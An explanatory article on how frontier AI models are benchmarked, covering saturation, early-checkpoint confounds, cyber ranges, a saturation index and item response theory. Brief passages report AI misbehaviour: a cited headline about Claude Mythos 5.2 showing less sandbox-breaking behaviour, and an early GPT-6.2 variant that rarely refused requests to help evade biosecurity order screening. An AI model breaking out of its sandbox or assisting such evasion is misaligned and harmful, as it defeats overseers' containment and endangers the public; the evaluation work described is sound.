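# Benchmark saturation and early-checkpoint confounds in evaluating frontier AI models

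## How frontier AI models are tested and compared

Benchmark saturation and early-checkpoint confounds can both make equal test scores misleading about how capable two AI models are. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when the best models score near the highest achievable score and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. An early-checkpoint confound occurs when someone mistakes the score of an early version of a model for the score of the version its developer released. Both problems mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because these models reach the top of the scale and outsiders get to test them before release.

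### What a tester has in hand

A large language model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and the model picks up most of its knowledge. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it follows instructions, keeps at long tasks and declines some requests. Throughout both stages, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal in what they can do.

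Developers usually put safeguards around a model, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) that block help with hacking or biological weapons. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strict safeguards and is open to the general public, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is limited to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a reply from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone who ran a hacking benchmark on Fable 5.2 through the ordinary service would therefore partly be scoring Opus 4.8.

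### How a score arises

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures what share of 1,829 software vulnerabilities, all already found and published by other people, a model can find again. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled by Anthropic, found 81.3%. In the terms of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each vulnerability is a task, each attempt to find it is a trial, and whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded is a grader.

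The grader may be a program, a second language model or a person. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, but a language model or a person has to judge an essay or a research summary. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers expected.

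Models do not give the same output every time, so testers repeat each task and average. If a benchmark has $n$ tasks, and a model makes $r$ attempts at each and succeeds in $c_i$ of its attempts at task $i$, then its average success rate is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{r}.$$

This number estimates pass@1, the chance that the model solves a task on the first try. Published results also include pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. The same model can score very differently on these metrics. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

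Average scores also don't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

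Much of the argument over which model is ahead has been about hacking, which testers measure with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The grader only has to check the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, sorts these tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience and expert-level tasks as typically needing more than ten years.

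A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. Even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks exercise one skill at a time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, whereas a real intruder has to chain together dozens of steps across several machines. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", whose 32 steps run from the first reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole corporate network, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model that completed each step 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish a 32-step attack in only about one run in five.

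A range can also yield more than one score from the same runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. That is 50% for someone who counts steps and 0% for someone who counts completed attacks. (Nor does either figure carry straight over to real networks. UK AISI cautions that its ranges had no active defenders, and that models paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.)

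The token budget and the scaffold both affect scores on both sorts of test. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write while attempting a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and up to 100 million on the range. Models kept making progress as the budget grew. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. AISI found that its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens that a plainer one needed.

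### Who tests, and when

A model's developer tests it first, before the public has access, and publishes the results at release in a system card, a long document on the model's training, abilities, safeguards and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November 2026, the day of the model's release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a set of "pre-deployment evaluations". System cards also include some outside results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an independent safety laboratory.

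Governments also test frontier models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. It has had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, which continue under updated agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently provided versions with reduced or no safeguards. The White House settled on a voluntary framework for such testing in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models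 remains hidden* (September 2026).

AISI's access is voluntary as well. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI therefore could not provide results for comparing the two models before release. Washington dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI was again among those that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

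The remaining testers are independent groups. METR, a non-profit, measures, among other things, how long a task AI models can complete on their own. SecureBio tests for abilities that could help someone misuse biology, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a dated account of one evaluation. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. During the evaluation, SecureBio asked an early variant, running without the outer layer of classifiers, for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders, and it rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test.

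An AISI staff member explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time to study a model before release. Testers who want to finish before the launch have to start on whatever version exists, so they end up testing early checkpoints. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

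### From equal scores to equal ability

Heron and Kestrel are hypothetical models from rival companies. On a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, with ten attempts at each, Heron succeeds in 910 of its 1,000 attempts and Kestrel in 905. Their scores are 91% and 90.5%, and a journalist writes that Kestrel has caught up.

The journalist concluded that A and B are about equally capable because they scored alike. "Capable" here can only mean capable at the kind of work in the benchmark. A programming test, for example, doesn't measure how well Kestrel translates poetry. People often infer equal capability from similar scores for real models too. Some did so in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI later explained that this was partly because some of the scores in circulation came from an early version of Mythos Preview.

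The inference depends on four premises. If any of them fails, Heron and Kestrel may still be equally good at programming, but the journalist can no longer infer that from the scores.

1. The scores belong to the versions meant. The journalist is writing about the Heron and the Kestrel that customers can use today. Suppose a government institute tested Kestrel five weeks before launch, and the developer went on training it afterwards. The 90.5% then belongs to a checkpoint that no customer has, and the journalist needs some further reason to think that the released Kestrel would score about the same.

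2. The test could have shown a difference. If Heron really is the better programmer, the benchmark has to contain tasks on which that would come out, tasks that Heron solves more often than Kestrel does. Perhaps it contains none. Perhaps 91 of the tasks are easy for both models and the other nine are faulty, so that no programmer alive could pass them. Heron's 91% would then be a perfect performance, and a far better model than Heron would get 91% too.

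3. Both models were tested under the same conditions. That means the same token budget, scaffold, tools, grader and way of counting attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects, a change of scaffold alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results. The connection to the model can matter as well: the developer Minimax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and a standard one. There is a real choice here, too. A single standard scaffold makes for a cleaner comparison of models, as Epoch AI observes, but a tester who wants to know the most that each can do will use the leading products, which differ from one model to the next.

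4. The data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Someone first has to decide how large that is. Call the margin $m$, and let $d$ be the true difference between Heron's and Kestrel's success rates, the one that endless testing on tasks of this kind would reveal. The premise is that the data leave only values of $d$ between $-m$ and $+m$ as plausible. The observed gap of half a point does not settle this, because scores wobble. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, with different prompts and settings, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions even that spread was not statistically significant. Suppose the results for Heron and Kestrel are compatible with anything from a 3-point lead for Kestrel to a 4-point lead for Heron. A company that cares only about differences of 5 points or more can treat the two as equal, and a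 company that cares about 2 points cannot. More data would narrow the range, though only for the kind of task in the benchmark: a million further attempts at 91 easy tasks and nine faulty ones would pin both scores down to a fraction of a point and leave the second premise exactly where it was.

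## What benchmark saturation is and how common it is

If the benchmark on which Heron and Kestrel tied really consists of 91 easy tasks and nine faulty ones, it is saturated. People who write about AI often call a benchmark saturated when some model has a very high score on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition and applies it to 60 benchmarks. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated if measurement error alone could produce the gaps between the top models' scores, and if those scores are close to the empirical ceiling, the highest score that results so far suggest any model can get.

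A benchmark is saturated only for a particular group of models at a particular date. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the five best models in the data of Akhtar and colleagues scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. By September 2026, the five best in the comparison table of OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* scored between 93.7% and 96.0%, which leaves frontier models little room to improve. But Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, still scored well below them on the same test, at 78.7%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026).

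### Stagnation, human level, contamination and mastery

Top models can also bunch together far below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. On LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers keep adding new questions, the first and fifth models were about one point apart at roughly 79%. If the remaining fifth of the questions are sound, a better model can still score clearly higher, which isn't possible on a saturated test. In the conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI as a case of stagnation that a later breakthrough ended. That version is now saturated, and the five models for which OpenAI lists a score in September 2026 all scored 97.5% or 98.5%.

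It is hard to tell at the time whether the models or the test is limiting scores. In 2025 Epoch AI pooled many runs of several models on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, and Epoch AI stated its conclusion in the title *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The next year, Epoch AI found errors in a large share of the problems, so the limit probably came from both the models and the test.

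Human-level performance is a separate matter again. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition, partly because good human baselines often don't exist and partly because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar interactive environments, is a clear example. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. (OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, which may account for part of the gap.)

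OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, meaning that Astra has no room left to improve on it. The benchmark is not saturated on the stricter definition, since about 70 points separate Astra from Opus 5. It can still be used to compare those two models, but not to compare Astra with its successor.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close variants of them. It can cause saturation, but it can also raise only one model's score and leave wide gaps between models. A test without contamination can also saturate because models got better. OpenAI worried about contamination on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine, on which Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. So it built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Contamination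 may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks may be harder and the scoring seems to differ. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution. Still, Astra's perfect score on old vulnerabilities was a poor predictor of its score on new ones.

The remaining explanation is genuine mastery. If a benchmark is sound and its tasks represent the skill that people care about, saturation is good news because it means the models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral. It is misleading when scores bunch together for some other reason, such as noise that swamps real differences or a shortage of hard tasks, and we can't identify the cause from the scores alone.

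### Why a perfect solver may not score 100%

The effective ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score a perfect solver could get. If a fraction $f$ of the tasks is impossible as posed, the ceiling is $C = 1 - f$, and a raw score $s$ is $s/C$ of what is attainable. Epoch AI had to estimate these ceilings when it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale, and it had difficulty with two of them.

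CyberGym has 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software. A model gets a description of a vulnerability and has to write code that crashes the program. To check that the model hit the right flaw, the grader counts the crash only if it doesn't also occur in the repaired version. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify a flaw, so it set the highest attainable score at 95%. It suspects that the true limit is lower. The prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and Anthropic has reported that frontier models produce a crash of some kind at least 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 83.6%, which Agarwal and Jain list as the best among the frontier models they surveyed, could therefore be 88% of the attainable score or nearly all of it.

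ExploitGym is a more extreme case. In each of its 898 tasks, the model must turn a known vulnerability into arbitrary code execution, which means getting the target to run any code the attacker chooses. Many vulnerabilities don't allow this, however good the attacker, and the benchmark's designers did not filter those out. They told Epoch AI privately that 60–70% of the tasks are probably possible, and Epoch AI used the midpoint, 65%, or about 584 tasks. If the same ceiling applies to the runs OpenAI reports, Astra's 42.4% is about 65% of the attainable score, or between 61% and 71% given the designers' range. A future model that scored 60% would look mediocre to anyone who assumed a maximum of 100%, even though it might have solved nearly every possible task.

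Some faulty tasks make even a perfect solver's result a matter of luck, as Epoch AI notes. If the solver cannot know which of two readings the grader expects, it will be right about half the time. The grader can also be faulty when the task is sound. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in public software, have tests that reject working fixes.

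Some score ceilings may also remain even after a benchmark is repaired. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some tasks have no determinate right answer, because what counts as good depends on the reader, and that this caps every model's score. In his comparison, the mathematics benchmarks whose top models bunch together all have top scores near 100%, while on most of the writing benchmarks the top models bunch well below the maximum. This pattern is consistent with his argument, but it would also appear if models had stopped improving at writing. His comparison can't rule out that explanation because his measure of bunching, which Akhtar and colleagues devised, doesn't account for where the ceiling is.

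### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the spread of the top scores on a benchmark's leaderboard with the expected error in those scores. They use the top five models because most of the leaderboards they found covered about five to seven recent strong ones. They write $s_1$ for the best score and $s_5$ for the fifth best.

They start with the standard error of a single score $s$, which is roughly the size of its chance variation:

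$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}.$$

With the actual number of questions $n$ under the root, this would be the textbook formula. They use the square root of $n$ instead, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Next comes the standard error of the difference between the best and fifth-best scores,

$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

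then the gap measured in units of that error, and finally the index itself:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

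If the best model scores 98% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 96%, the two products $s(1-s)$ are 0.0196 and 0.0384, which add up to 0.058. Dividing this by 31.6, which is 1,000 to the power 0.5, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043. The gap of 0.02 is then 0.47 standard errors, and $S$ is about 0.80, or "high". If the exponent is 1 instead of 0.5, the same scores give a standard error of 0.0076 and a gap of 2.6 standard errors, and $S$ is about 0.001, or "very low".

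Akhtar and colleagues present the exponent of 0.5 as a compromise. They explain that benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and that with the full count the largest ones would have tiny errors and would hardly ever register as saturated. Another possible reason for a smaller exponent is that scores also vary with the prompt and the scaffold, and adding questions doesn't reduce this variation. But nobody derived the exponent from measurements of it.

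Akhtar and colleagues also tested how their results change with the exponent and the number of top models used. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0 left 23.3% of labels unchanged, and using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues emphasise the stable ranking and point out that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label. These points reasonably support statements that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but they give much less support to a count of saturated benchmarks, which depends entirely on where the labels fall.

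Their five worked cases give a feel for the scale:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | $R$ | $S$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | low |

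LiveBench comes out as more saturated than MATH-500, even though its top models score about 79% and those on MATH-500 score 98–99%. The formula makes this likely because $s(1-s)$ is largest at 50% and zero at 100%, so the same gap between models amounts to fewer standard errors in the middle of the scale. If the two models in the example had scored 51% and 49%, $S$ would have been 0.98 instead of 0.80. The index also has no term for the distance to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model's distance from it is always zero. $S$ therefore measures how closely scores are bunched, anywhere on the scale. Telling whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnant still requires finding out how high the scores could go.

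The labels also don't match ordinary significance testing. The study counts two models as statistically alike when the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors, and a gap of 1.96 gives an $S$ of about 0.02. The top models on Humanity's Last Exam are 1.23 standard errors apart, so they count as statistically alike even though the benchmark is labeled as having "low" saturation. This happens because the formula uses a reduced question count. With all 2,500 questions, the same gap would be nearly nine standard errors.

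### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each of the final 60, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers are public.

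Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the authors describe as "nearly half", and 14 of those had at least 0.9. A larger exponent always lowers $S$, so using the full question count would have left the number at 29 or reduced it, and using an exponent of 0 would have left it at 29 or raised it. The authors acknowledge that the sample leans towards famous tests, and some of the leaderboards were out of date. It is more accurate to say that on about half of the best-known language benchmarks, the gap between the first and fifth models was small for a test of that size.

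The evidence that saturation rates increase with age is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the high rate among the youngest is more striking than the increase. The average index in the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, was 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. The study reports that this trend is not statistically significant. Age is one of the two most consistent factors in a regression on all the properties together, but that model fits many terms to 60 data points. The study also compares old and new benchmarks at a single time and does not follow any benchmark as it ages. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, calls the trend "suggestive rather than evidence of a benchmark-aging law", which seems right.

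Test size is the other consistent factor, and larger tests have lower indices. This is at least partly because the formula includes the number of questions. With top scores of 98% and 96%, a test with 100 questions gets an $S$ of 0.93, while one with 10,000 gets 0.50. Building larger tests is still good advice, since more questions reduce error, but the study can't establish how much of the association is due to properties of real benchmarks rather than the formula.

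Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions the public never sees. Many people expect private test sets to last longer because developers can't train on them, but Akhtar and Reuel list this among the myths that the study refutes. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have found a benefit. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, four drawn at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple comparison of saturated and unsaturated tests would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

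Several other expected differences shrank once benchmark age was considered. Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Benchmarks with known defects, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more often saturated, but they were also older. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, though age may still contribute to that difference.

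Some of this guesswork would be unnecessary if developers and benchmark authors published error estimates with their scores, but they seldom do. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

Tier 4 is the research-level part of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest problems can take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved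 the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records its May 2026 announcement that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of these are public, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

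Even in the worst case, the corrections explain only part of the rise. If every correct solution to the 19 faulty problems in the original 50 was marked wrong, the old version's effective ceiling was 62%, and the old scores of 5%, 13% and 38% would become roughly 8%, 21% and 61%. The corrections would then account for up to 23 of the 60 points gained since GPT-5.4 Pro, and for very little of the rise since July 2025. The new version seems to have an effective ceiling at or very near 100%, because AI systems have solved every problem at least once.

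Leakage could also have inflated OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though the difference is not statistically significant. This is evidence about GPT-5.4 Pro, not about Astra.

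Tier 4 also shows how the two senses of saturation can differ. The next-best scores in OpenAI's table are 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Putting these into the formula gives an $S$ of about 0.18, or "low". Epoch AI was still right that the tier has little further use at the frontier, because a model better than Astra could solve at most one more problem.

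Astra also had room to improve in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. That is remarkable by the standards of a year earlier, but a better model could still solve some of the other 66.

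Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 hard questions written by experts in many subjects, have risen more slowly. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot, the top score was about 38% and the fifth-best about 26%, calculated from the gap and standard error they report. By September 2026, OpenAI listed scores between 57.2% and 65.0% for four models with access to tools.

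The scores also moved closer together as they rose. The four models in OpenAI's table give an $S$ of roughly 0.53, up from 0.22, although three of the models come from one company and the index normally uses more than four. Astra, which led Tier 4 by almost ten points, came last of the four here. Reported scores for the same model can also differ slightly. OpenAI gives Claude Opus 5 63.6%, while Agarwal and Jain found 64.7% in the public record.

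### Missing scores

Once a test is saturated, developers tend to stop reporting it. Agarwal and Jain looked at the published results of four leading models in August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They found no score for any of them on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that was once the standard benchmark. Developers had also stopped reporting two older programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. They now favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the newer versions of ARC-AGI.

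This makes sense, since another score of 99% would tell readers little, but it leaves gaps that are hard to interpret. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer with no published score may not have run the test, may have kept the result private, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have a model to which the test doesn't apply, and readers can't tell which from the public record. They found, for example, that Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. A month later OpenAI listed Opus 5 at 73.7% on version 1.1 of that benchmark, just behind Astra at 74.1%, which suggests that the missing score wasn't a sign of poor performance.

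Developers further from the frontier still report results on older tests, where their models look best. Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, according to Agarwal and Jain. That would have put it third among the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data, behind OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 and ahead of Claude Opus 4. It scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best frontier model in the same survey scored 64.7%.

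## Why a saturated test hides differences in ability

A benchmark of 91 easy tasks and nine faulty ones is an extreme case. Most real benchmarks saturate more gradually because their tasks vary in difficulty, and as models improve, one task after another becomes too easy to show differences between them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams, lets us calculate how much information a test still provides about two models as their scores rise.

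### The item response curve

Item response theory calls every task or question an item, and uses a curve to describe the chance that a test-taker gets it right. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this version to language models:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

$P$ is the chance that a model solves the item, $\theta$ (theta) is the model's ability, and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model has an even chance of success when $\theta$ equals $b$. The item's discrimination, $a$, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If $a$ is large, models with ability just below $b$ nearly always fail and those just above it nearly always succeed. If $a$ is close to zero, weak and strong models do about equally well, which often means something is wrong with the item. Hofmann and colleagues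 found that many such items had wrong answers in the answer key.

Nobody observes these numbers directly. Researchers estimate them from a table of which models solved which items.

On a benchmark where every item has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a model of ability 0 solves 50% of the items and a model of ability 1 solves 73%. If both models improve by four units, to abilities 4 and 5, they score 98.2% and 99.3%, which most readers would call a tie. The gap in ability is still one unit, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 23 points to 1.1.

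Statisticians measure what an answer reveals about ability with a quantity called Fisher information, which for this curve is

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

An item's information is largest when $P$ is one half, where it equals $a^2/4$, and it falls towards zero as success becomes certain, because a tester who already knows that the model will get the item right learns almost nothing from watching it do so. With $a = 1$, one answer carries 0.25 units of information about a model of ability 0 and only 0.0066 about a model of ability 5. The precision of an ability estimate depends on the total information over all the items, so it would take about 38 items to measure the stronger model as precisely as one item measures the weaker one.

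Since real items differ in difficulty, a model can find most of a benchmark easy and still find some items hard. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, fitted a related curve to the answers of 12 models, several of them from 2023, on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. In the middle of the models' ability range, 44% of the items carried almost no information, and at the top, 88% did. But this calculation treats the estimated difficulty of each item as exact. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in those estimates, the 88% fell to 6.5%. The 88% shouldn't be taken literally, because the difficulty of an item that nearly every model solves is hard to estimate.

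The single number $\theta$ is also a simplification. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* makes the limitation explicit: under this curve, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, a model with higher ability has a better predicted chance on every item. Real models are less orderly. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. So $\theta$ is best read as average ability at the kind of work in the test. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one estimate, builds on a similar curve.)

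Results from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, show the compression at the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, a gap of about 1.4 units on the curve with $a = 1$. On some simpler network attacks, the two scored 94% and 100%. A model 1.4 units above one that scores 94% would have an expected score of 98.4%, and on a small set of tasks it could easily get everything right. A much better model could too, so the scores on the simpler attacks are consistent with a gap of 1.4 units and with almost any larger one.

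### How many items it takes

A larger test can make up for a small gap in scores, up to a point. Suppose each model answers its own random sample of $n$ items, once each, and the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two models that are equal. The standard formula for the number of items per model is

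$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The same one-unit gap in ability then requires very different numbers of items:

| Position on the scale | Weaker model | Stronger model | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 50.0% | 73.1% | about 66 |
| Near the top | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 1,500 |
| Near the top, with 5% of items unsolvable | 93.3% | 94.4% | about 7,900 |

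Scores near the top are less noisy than scores in the middle, so the sum in the square brackets falls by a factor of 18 between the first and second rows. But the squared gap in the denominator falls by a factor of more than 400, so the tester needs about 23 times as many items.

The unsolvable items barely change the gap between the scores, which is still 1.1 points, but they make the noise term almost five times as large. This is because one model's random sample may include more of them than the other's, and both models get nearly every other item right. A test of 2,500 questions, the size of Humanity's Last Exam, would be far too small to separate the models reliably with separate random samples, even though their scores, now 93% and 94%, appear to leave comfortable room for improvement.

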